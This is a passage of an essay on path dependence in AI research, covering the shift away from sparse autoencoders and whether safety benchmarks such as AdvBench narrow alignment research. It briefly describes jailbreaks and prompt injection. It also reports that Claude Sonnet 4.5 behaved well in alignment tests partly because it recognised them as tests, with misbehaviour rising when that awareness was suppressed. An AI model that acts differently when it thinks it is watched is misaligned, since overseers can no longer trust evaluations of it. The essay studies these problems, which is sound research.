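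A researcher who switches alone to another supported model loses days, not the years that a laboratory scientist loses with specialised materials. The larger loss is in recognition, since the new model lacks a published circuit that reviewers know. That loss is shrinking, because newer tests do not need a circuit already worked out by hand. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) proposes a benchmark with four tasks and five models, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest built on it, with a public ranking. For circuits, the score measures how well the chosen components reproduce the whole model's behaviour as the circuit grows, so organisers can add new models without first mapping them. The measure is still indirect, because a set of components could reproduce the behaviour without being the ones that the model normally uses.

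Researchers already use better alternatives to GPT-2 small for studying capable models. Outsiders have no such alternatives for studying closed models, however much they are prepared to spend. The case for other architectures is harder to judge because few people have tried the same methods on them, though preliminary support in the main library now makes a larger trial easier.

Researchers and toolmakers have also responded to complaints. After years of requests for new models, the maintainers of TransformerLens rebuilt it without breaking most existing code. The project also shows how fragile shared tools can be. Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026, when his predecessor had to step back, and he plans to remove the old way of loading models in the next major version. Groups with years of work that relies on it will then have to update their code or stay on an old version.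 Some of them may change models at the same time.

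## Did interpretability researchers leave sparse autoencoders when results disappointed?

Researchers can swap one model for another within days, but a method may be harder to give up because their code, skills and published claims depend on it. Sparse autoencoders are a good test of this. Interpretability researchers adopted them in large numbers after late 2023, AI companies paid for expensive collections of them, and unfavourable results began to accumulate in early 2025. In a locked-in field, people and money would have stayed with the method despite these results.

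### How the method works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in a space with many dimensions. An activation is a list of numbers that defines an arrow in this space. If the hypothesis is right, each activation is the sum of a few concept arrows of different lengths.

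A sparse autoencoder looks for those concept directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers. An encoder turns each list into strengths for 73,728 possible features, of which only 80 to 320 are active at a time, depending on the setting. A decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original list. In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

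loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The researcher chooses λ. A higher value gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and λ is 0.1. One feature in the dictionary points in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), and two others point along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The diagonal feature reproduces the activation by itself with a strength of 5, so the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The other two reproduce it just as well with strengths of 3 and 4, but their loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training favours the single feature. Training also makes the autoencoder slightly understate that feature's strength, because a strength of 4.95 lowers the loss to 0.4975. Newer designs avoid this distortion by limiting how many features are active instead of penalising their strengths.

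To work out what each feature means, a language model then usually reads the passages that activate that feature most strongly and writes a short label. Nothing in this process checks whether the original model uses the feature. The autoencoder is trained to describe the activations accurately with few features, and the original model may not compute with those features.

### A large investment in a few models

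Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each autoencoder. Training one for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would take about 13 days at that rate. A complete collection takes far more computing time because it covers larger models, several places in each layer and several dictionary sizes.

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, which saved other researchers from having to train their own. Google DeepMind said the work took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 20 petabytes of stored activations. Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, followed in December 2025 and took about 110 petabytes of storage. Another group made Llama Scope for one of Meta's models.

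Researchers built other shared tools around these collections. SAELens is a software library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can type a sentence and see which features respond, along with their labels. SAEBench, from 2025, is a set of tests for comparing autoencoders.

A collection of sparse autoencoders is specialised capital because each autoencoder fits one layer of one model. The directions in Gemma mean nothing in Llama, so a researcher who wants to study a different model has to find another collection or train one. Changes to the same model do less harm to an autoencoder's usefulness. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and found that the original autoencoders still worked on the reduced models, with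 a slight loss of quality.

The tools also influence which questions people ask. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. Features whose labels described a meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in a reworded English sentence. Karne could test this at only four of the model's 62 layers because Neuronpedia had labels for no others. This restriction was reasonable, since the study deliberately used the tools that practitioners use.

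### The evidence against it

In 2024, Google DeepMind described its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic properties. The team then decided to test whether the autoencoders were useful for anything. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* that if the method would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, it should already outperform simpler methods at something.

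Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They trained detectors on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a detector built from a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar examples.

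The linear probe did better instead, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 means it ranked every harmful request above every harmless one. A detector using a single feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. When Smith and colleagues ran the linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, its score on unfamiliar examples fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the copy had lost relevant information.

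The autoencoders did help in one way, by showing that only the harmless examples contained questions, which a detector could have exploited. The team removed this and similar flaws before the comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe.

Other groups had already reported similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared detectors on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, where they thought autoencoders might have an advantage. On average, ordinary methods did better in every condition. The lead authors had been more hopeful in an earlier post, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they described the new results as "substantially more negative". This study isn't independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both. AxBench,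 a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in January 2025, is more independent. It tested ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods, the best of which was asking for the concept in the prompt.

Later studies tested whether the features were meaningful at all. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the model's own neurons. On SAEBench's test of detecting concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder scored 0.879, the neurons 0.876 and a model with random weights 0.837. Most of the score therefore did not depend on what the model had learned.

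Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them had found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth 43%. They then trained autoencoders on real models with parts of them held at or near random values:

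| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem. In the baseline that best matched the fully trained version on the first two tests, each feature had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction, where 1 means identical. Such a feature can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to its start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so it could learn a good deal. The comparison is stronger evidence against the tests, which barely distinguished fully trained autoencoders from restricted ones.

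Chanin (2026), a developer of SAELens, reached a similar verdict on SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. At one setting of one test, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On two of the tests, scores could fall as an autoencoder received more training. He could reliably tell four similar designs apart on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured only the quality of the copy.

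Weak tests help explain why the disappointing results took time to appear. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it spent much of 2024 improving the balance between copying a model's activations accurately and using few active features, and that it would have progressed faster with practical tasks. Researchers could keep improving that balance without learning whether sparse autoencoders were useful.

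### Who moved, and how quickly

Smith and colleagues announced on 26 March 2025 that their team would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. This was about 17 months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had made the method popular, and about two months after AxBench. They said their own experiment would not have been enough to justify the decision without the other negative results. They suspected that the field was "over-invested" in sparse autoencoders, but did not call them useless.

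Around the start of December 2025 the team published its wider "pragmatic" programme, which starts from a safety problem and tries the simplest method first. Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in the company's alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers contrasted a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with that awareness. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the programme as a move away from complete reverse-engineering.

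| Group | Work on sparse autoencoders | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, 2024 | Linear probes and practical safety tasks, though it also released Gemma Scope 2 |
| OpenAI | Autoencoders for GPT-4, 2024 | Weight-sparse transformers, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Autoencoders for a small model in 2023 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 | Cross-layer transcoders, a related method, 2025 |
| Lee Sharkey's group | Early tests on artificial data, 2022 | Splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations |
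| Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina | A new autoencoder design, 2025 | Small models trained to be sparse, 2026 |

At OpenAI, Leo Gao led both the GPT-4 work and the later work on weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the connections between neurons to zero so that the model's circuits are simple enough to trace directly. Anthropic moved least from sparse autoencoders. Its researchers traced how Claude plans and reasons by using transcoders, which also learn a large dictionary of features. A transcoder predicts what part of a model will do with its input, whereas an autoencoder copies an activation. In July 2026, Anthropic published work on representations that a model can put into words.

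Outside the large companies, the Stanford researchers published negative results on sparse autoencoders before DeepMind did, and Sharkey's group left the method partly because of theoretical doubts. But many other academics kept using it. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still called it "a standard tool", while listing its failures over several pages.

Some of the 2026 papers study the method's defects, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines why autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for designs that would find the same features each time, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good scores do not always need very large amounts of training data. The others apply the method in new fields. *Sparse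 probes and murky physics* (2026) applies it to a model that simulates fluids and similar systems, and cites earlier uses in biology, radiology and weather forecasting. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies it to models that control robots.

Only the second kind looks like a method spreading after its early users had begun to doubt it. Even there, researchers often want to discover what a model represents, and DeepMind still recommends sparse autoencoders for that. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on sparse autoencoders appear each year, or how many come from universities, so the claim that academics moved later rests on examples.

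### What the defenders say

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not give detectors that cope better with unfamiliar examples, because nobody had a strong reason to expect a few meaningful concepts to do this better than a linear probe. He thought that when simple methods win, this usually means interpretability as a whole is less necessary, not that one of its tools is bad. A co-author of the post answered that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

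Marks thought that interpretability would be most valuable where researchers cannot collect data that separates a good reason for a model's answer from a bad one. His example was a classifier trained to guess people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender and profession always go together. With an autoencoder, researchers can find and remove the features that concern gender, without any examples that separate the two. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but argued that harder cases would have no such shortcut. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but it concerns what the method might do on problems that nobody has yet tested.

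*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a geometric defence of sparse autoencoders. If a concept occupies a curved surface instead of a single direction, several different sets of features can describe it equally well. Two autoencoders could then learn different features without either being wrong. Changing one feature would also move the activation off the surface, which would explain why steering often fails. This account explains several of the bad results, but it gives up the simple assumption that made the method attractive, that each feature would stand for one concept.

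In a third defence, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga thinks that the field has overcorrected. The post says that autoencoders still reproduce only about 80% of the variation in activations, but that they find many concepts people can recognise and that better designs may come. It also admits that they "did not help me at all" in a different kind of interpretability research. In a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, another critic objected to the standard of judgement, asking whether Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The comparison shows why some research deserves support before it proves useful, but it does not help a funder decide which research that is.

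### Why it was easier to leave than a tokamak

The early choice of sparse autoencoders was sensible. Scientists had used similar methods to break signals into simple parts since the 1990s, and the first results on small language models were good. The hope that the method would give a complete and correct list of a model's concepts has since weakened. Nanda, who had encouraged many newcomers to work on sparse autoencoders, has given up most of that hope. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". Studies of star biologists suggest that influential scientists can hold newcomers to an approach, but here one of the best-known figures made it easier to leave.

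Leaving was also easy. A linear probe takes far less computing than an autoencoder, and DeepMind's researchers say their skills carried over well to other safety problems. They could drop the method as a research priority within weeks, while governments have stayed with ITER despite its long delays. The money already spent on Gemma Scope did not stop them, because others could keep using the collection without further spending. It is less clear why they released a second, larger collection. The work may already have been under way, or they may have thought outsiders still wanted the tool. Either way, the release gave outsiders a reason to keep using it.

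Linear probes are better than sparse autoencoders for detecting a known concept when examples are available, and prompts or simple contrasts are usually better for steering. Sparse autoencoders are still a serious option for discovering something nobody thought to look for. DeepMind credits them with helping to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping researchers extract a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. But search tools that need no access to a model's internals can also do well at that kind of task.

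The methods that aim to replace sparse autoencoders need much more compute. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built models in which every layer must express its activations as a few active features. The rest of the model can use only those features, so there is no doubt about whether they are real. They estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters, such a model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary one of similar ability, compared with 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse models. Both kinds of model have to be trained from scratch, so they cannot explain the models that companies have already deployed. A sparse autoencoder can be added to an existing model, which is a good reason to keep using one.

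Contrary evidence led some of the researchers who knew sparse autoencoders best to change course within a few months. It had much less effect on the free autoencoder collections, labels and courses that new researchers encounter first. A doctoral student in 2026 can download a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 in minutes, but would need a large computing budget to train a model that is interpretable by design.

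## Do safety benchmarks hold alignment research to one approach?

Researchers who study how models behave have many agreed tests, whereas interpretability researchers have had few. A safety benchmark scores an AI system on what it does when something could go wrong, for instance when a user asks for help with a crime. Recent reviews list about two hundred safety benchmarks. Koch and Peterson argued that benchmarks helped narrow machine learning to one approach. Safety benchmarks could do the same to alignment research if reviewers, funders and companies took a new method seriously only after it improved a familiar score.

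### What a refusal rate measures

AdvBench is one of the best-known safety benchmarks. Andy Zou and colleagues released it in 2023 alongside an automatic method for finding jailbreaks. Its main part consists of about 500 short requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a bomb or code for a computer virus. A researcher sends each request to a model, usually with a jailbreak attached, and a program searches the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In the simplest version of the test, any answer without such a phrase counts as a success for the attacker:

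attack success rate = answers without a refusal phrase ÷ requests sent

If 450 of 500 answers contain a refusal phrase, the attack success rate is 10%. Anyone can run this test without paying people to read the answers, and groups that use the same requests and the same list of phrases can compare their results.

The program mistakenly counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the instructions, and it counts a muddled, useless answer as a successful attack. Many researchers now ask a language model to judge the answers instead. This catches more of these mistakes, but the results then depend on the choice of judge.

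A model can also get a perfect score on AdvBench by refusing every request, including harmless questions about chemistry. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) describes a newer benchmark, NESSiE, that prevents this by giving full credit only if a model withholds forbidden information and also provides the permitted information in a matching task.

Refusal rates treat all requests as equally common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a correction that takes account of how often people make each kind of request:

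estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates came from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
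| Hate or toxic content | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column differs from the published figures for violence and sexual content (about 11,500 and 1,200), which do not follow from the formula. The general point still holds, because all four refusal rates look high, yet the model would let through about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as for self-harm. The formula also leaves out how serious each failure is, and one answer that helps someone hurt themselves may do more damage than hundreds of explicit stories.

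AdvBench also covers only what a model writes, while AI agents can send emails and run commands. Li, Fung and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent might refuse to describe malware and still run a command that downloads it. And AdvBench could not detect a model that refused all 500 requests while pursuing a goal of its own, which is one of the main worries in alignment.

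Solanke reports that the paper introducing AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, although it is still an unreviewed preprint. That number overstates how many people use the benchmark, because many researchers cite the paper for the jailbreak method it also introduced.

### How much of safety research relies on automatic scores

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what safety researchers do. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to sort them by title and abstract, and it identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. The columns below do not add up to 100% because a paper could use several of the listed methods or none.

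| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 93.8% is the share of papers that use automatic scoring, whether they test on a shared benchmark such as AdvBench or on questions the researchers wrote themselves. It therefore shows that safety researchers accept one form of evidence far more readily than others, but not whether they depend on the same few tests.

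Three of the study's 19 subfields account for 72% of the safety papers. These are interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training, which changes a model's behaviour through further training (398). Benchmarks cannot explain why interpretability is the largest, because it grew while it had few agreed tests. Scores on benchmarks like AdvBench matter most in red-teaming and alignment training, which together make up about 38% of the papers.

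Only 28 papers dealt with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or control, which means keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. The gap may be less serious than it looks, because the study did not cover reports from companies, government institutes and non-profit groups, where much of the work on these subjects appears. The language model that decided which papers belonged in the count also read only their abstracts, and a second model agreed with 85% of its decisions.

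The field is also very young. Its output at these conferences rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and about 85% of the papers appeared in the last two years. AdvBench and several other popular tests already existed when most of these papers were written. If newcomers tend to start with existing tools, early tests could have had an unusually large influence, though the study does not record which tests researchers used.

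Silva is mainly concerned with what safety researchers leave out. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black communities. This is partly because the study's definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. But among all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, Silva found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety. Papers that name Black communities often draw on audits, deployed systems or interviews with participants. That evidence takes more time to collect than an automatic score, and safety papers rarely include it.

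### Hundreds of benchmarks, few in common use

Most safety researchers don't appear to use the same benchmarks, as they presumably would if benchmarks were holding them to one approach. Solanke's catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks puts only seven in its "Popular" tier, and 137 have code repositories that nobody is keeping up to date. Even scores with the same name can measure different things. Depending on the benchmark, a high refusal rate can mean that a model rightly turns down harmful requests, wrongly turns down harmless ones, or rightly declines to answer when it is unsure.

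Solanke concludes that the field's main problem is fragmentation, but Solanke's totals would also fit a field that relied mostly on the seven popular benchmarks. If each of the seven appears in 100 papers and each of the other 188 in two, the seven account for 700 of 1,076 uses, or 65%. If the seven appear in only 20 papers each, they account for 140 of 516 uses, or 27%. Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated the use of machine learning datasets was by counting uses and calculating a Gini coefficient, but none of these safety reviews includes such a figure.

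*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, provides the closest thing to a count of uses. It reviews 144 open datasets published up to December 2024 and checks which ones companies used when releasing the 29 models behind the top 50 places on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. The companies used 14 of the datasets, six of them in only one release. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was used most, in eight releases. Nine widely used collections of benchmarks drew on 26 of the datasets, but 17 of these appeared in only one collection. Companies and benchmark organisers therefore used a small share of the available datasets, and mostly chose different ones.

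There are some signs of path dependence, though. The five datasets that companies used most all came out in 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the 144 datasets had come out since the start of 2023. Two of the five ask a model to finish a piece of text, a format that suited language models before chatbots became common. Röttger and colleagues say that such datasets no longer reflect how people use these systems. A company may still prefer an old test because its competitors have already published their scores on it.

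New datasets also reuse material from older ones. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Two benchmarks with different names may therefore contain many of the same requests, so counting names makes the field look more varied than it is. The counts are also uncertain. Röttger and colleagues found more new datasets in 2024 than in 2023, while Solanke found 18% fewer new benchmarks.

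Citation counts are another way to check. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 31 safety benchmark papers on jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) with 382 other papers on the same subjects. After adjusting for age, the benchmark papers did not have significantly more citations than the others, but their code was more popular on GitHub. Benchmark papers with a highly cited author tended to have more citations, while code quality made no detectable difference.

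This is weaker evidence against concentration than it seems, because the test compares typical papers in the two groups. A field could depend heavily on two or three benchmarks even if the typical benchmark paper had an ordinary number of citations. Under the study's rules, AdvBench's paper would probably count as a non-benchmark paper, since it mainly presents an attack.

Chu and colleagues also measured how hard it is to start using a benchmark. Only 39% of the 31 papers came with code that ran without changes. When the code did run, setting it up and running it took about two hours on average, even for testers with relevant experience. That is far less than the years a biologist or a collider physicist can lose by changing direction. The need for repairs also makes results on the same benchmark less comparable than they look, because two groups may have fixed its code in different ways.

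### What benchmark developers use themselves

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. All five said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in companies said they used red-teaming, records of user activity, and user feedback, which they could update as their products changed. One interviewee suspected that companies publish benchmarks partly for publicity. Another had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone used it.

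Five people, mostly recruited through the researchers' professional networks, cannot represent the field, and the benchmarks they had built mostly covered subjects such as bias and mental health. But the companies' release reports suggest something similar. Of the 29 releases that Röttger and colleagues examined, 16 reported safety results. Eleven of those relied at least partly on private data, including three that reported only private tests.

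Companies therefore do not depend much on public benchmarks, at least for deciding whether a product is safe. Outside researchers cannot see a company's user records and can study a closed model only through its answers, so a public benchmark is often their best tool. It makes sense for them to use it, but academic researchers may then spend years improving scores that have little influence on what companies do.

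### What most of the tests have in common

Different benchmarks can reflect the same idea of what safety is. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well the risk they tested was understood. They classed 170, or 81%, as tests of known risks with fixed questions, such as a list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of known risks. Five tested problems that researchers had documented in other areas but seldom treated as safety issues, and only two looked for wholly unexpected behaviour.

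Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a benchmark needs a scoring rule, and nobody can write one for a failure they have not imagined. But a test need not be a fixed list, as the 33 benchmarks that search for new examples show. In one of the two open-ended studies, researchers used language models to write large numbers of test questions, which revealed behaviour they had not predicted.

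Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they separated the levels of harm. Of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue, 165 use only English.

Li, Fung and colleagues looked at 40 benchmarks for agents. Researchers published two of them in 2023 and many more in 2025, as agents came into wider use, so the field does move to new subjects when the technology changes. But these benchmarks still test threats from outside the agent, such as a malicious user or a hidden instruction on a web page, much more often than problems inside it, such as an aim that its developers did not intend.

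A benchmark built around an attacker favours methods that block attackers. Suppose one researcher trains a model to refuse more jailbreaks and cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 5%. Another finds a way to tell whether a model is hiding a goal, but no popular benchmark includes a model with a hidden goal. The first researcher can report a number that any reviewer understands, while the second must build a test and persuade people that it is fair before anyone can judge the method. Machine learning benchmarks also put newcomers at a disadvantage, but in this case the popular benchmarks cannot score the second method at all.

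### When a safety score follows general ability

A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined the results of ordinary capability benchmarks into one measure of each model's general ability, then checked how closely safety scores followed it. Many followed it closely, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety.

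For example, suppose that safety scores across many models follow a straight line:

expected safety score = 25 + 0.75 × capability score

Suppose safety scores rise with capability, so that a model with a capability score of 60 should score 70 on safety and one with a capability score of 80 should score 85. The second model is 15 points safer by this measure, though nobody has done any safety work. If a researcher then raises its safety score from 85 to 92 without changing its capability, safety research has contributed those seven points. Someone who looked only at the raw scores would think that building a bigger model had done about twice as much good as the research.

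Benchmarks like this would keep a field focused on making models more capable. Ren and colleagues tested models that are now at least two years old, and their results varied between benchmarks, so the same tests may behave differently today. The check is still useful because it needs only published scores. TruthfulQA shows how safety and capability tests can be confused. It was the most popular safety dataset in the releases that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, yet companies often presented it as a test of capability.

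Greater knowledge can also make a model less safe. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-2 with GPT-5, which has far more knowledge and might count as less safe because it could help with tasks, such as designing a weapon, that GPT-2 could not do at all.

### Does safety have right answers?

The strongest theoretical objection to safety benchmarks is that researchers have no agreed facts to check them against. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., ICML 2026) makes this case. Whether a system is safe or aligned depends on standards that people have to work out together and often disagree about, whereas the rules of Go are fixed before a game begins and whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. Philosophers have described several conflicting meanings of alignment, and statisticians have shown that some reasonable definitions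 of fairness cannot all hold at once.

Lotfi and colleagues also say that researchers had decades to learn that better scores on capability benchmarks usually went with real progress, but nobody has yet shown this for safety benchmarks. If the field settles on its present scores too early, researchers may keep improving at something that turns out not to matter. Lotfi and colleagues accept that safety needs measurement, but they object to using scores to decide which research survives before anyone has checked what the scores mean.

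One benchmark developer who worked on mental health told Li, Tang and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Li, Tang and colleagues also report that 94% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review disclosed uncertainty about the labels on their questions, and that developers often dealt with it by dropping borderline cases. Dropping these cases makes a benchmark more consistent, but they may be the ones on which people most need guidance.

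However, safety and capability benchmarks differ less than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Another interviewed developer had found serious disagreement among the people who labelled some of the most cited image benchmarks. Translation has no single right answer either, yet researchers made steady progress by comparing systems' output with human translations.

Many questions about safety also have factual answers, such as whether an agent sent a customer's private data to a stranger. Solanke describes AuditBench, which tests how well AI investigators find hidden behaviour in a model. Such tests can have a right answer because researchers know what behaviour they planted. Planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than behaviour that arises by accident, which raises the question of how far the results carry over. Researchers who check their methods on small models with known structure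 face the same question.

Lotfi and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that researchers lack experience to check the scores against. If a translation program is bad, users notice within minutes, and developers can compare complaints with benchmark scores. Severe harms from AI should be rare, and developers cannot let many happen in order to learn from them. A benchmark of 500 questions is too small to rule out rare failures. Even if a model failed none of the questions, its true failure rate on similar ones could be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a standard approximation at 95% confidence), or 6,000 failures per million. Only 0.8% of the safety papers in Silva's study drew on systems in real use, where researchers could look for such failures.

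Li, Fung and colleagues' results also bear on whether safety is a single property that one score could measure. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful tasks, hidden instructions, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 across the four benchmarks. Sets of four random rankings average 0.25, and about 94% of them would agree at least as well as the benchmarks did.

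This does not show that any of the four benchmarks is wrong, because a model can be good at resisting hidden instructions and bad at following rules. But a field or regulator that picked one of them as its measure of safety would also be choosing which models to call safe. It is somewhat reassuring that researchers have not yet settled on a single score, as Lotfi and colleagues fear they will.

### Could official guidance fix a benchmark in place?

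Lotfi and colleagues warn that governments are starting to build benchmark methods into regulation, and that legal standards are far harder to revise than a research community's habits. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft advice in 2026 on how to run automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Neither the Act's requirement nor NIST's advice obliges anyone to use a particular benchmark.

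Company policies give an early indication of how far official priorities steer research. Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks that say which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. According to Silva, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and so influence which evaluations people build and which research gets funded. Yet Silva counted only 11 conference papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities and one on biological risk. Academic researchers had evidently not followed the frameworks' priorities by 2025, though companies may have done much of this work in private.

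The danger of lock-in is greater if a law requires a specific test. Suppose that a law let companies release a model only if it refused 95% of the requests in one public dataset. Companies would train their models on similar requests, and the text of the dataset would soon end up in training data. One benchmark developer told Li, Tang and colleagues that a test question is valid only until somebody shares it, and he gives each of his datasets an expected expiry date. Researchers could still write a better test, but companies would have little reason to run it, because only the official one would count. The law would give the official test the increasing returns that safety benchmarks have so far mostly lacked.

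Such a rule would also need someone to maintain the test. Four of the five developers had not updated their benchmarks since publishing them and had no plans to, mainly because the work was expensive and brought them little reward. In Solanke's catalogue, 137 of 195 code repositories were out of date, so an official who chose a benchmark from it at random would probably pick one that nobody maintains.

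Other branches of engineering avoid some of this by regulating the result. Yu and colleagues point to safety integrity levels, which set a maximum probability of dangerous failure for equipment such as industrial control systems. As methods improve, engineers can change how they show that equipment meets that limit. AI developers cannot yet do the same, because they cannot estimate how often a system will fail in use from its pass rate on a fixed set of questions. Until someone can make that estimate, officials who want a number will be tempted to use whichever benchmark score is already popular.

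## How can a field share tools and still change direction?

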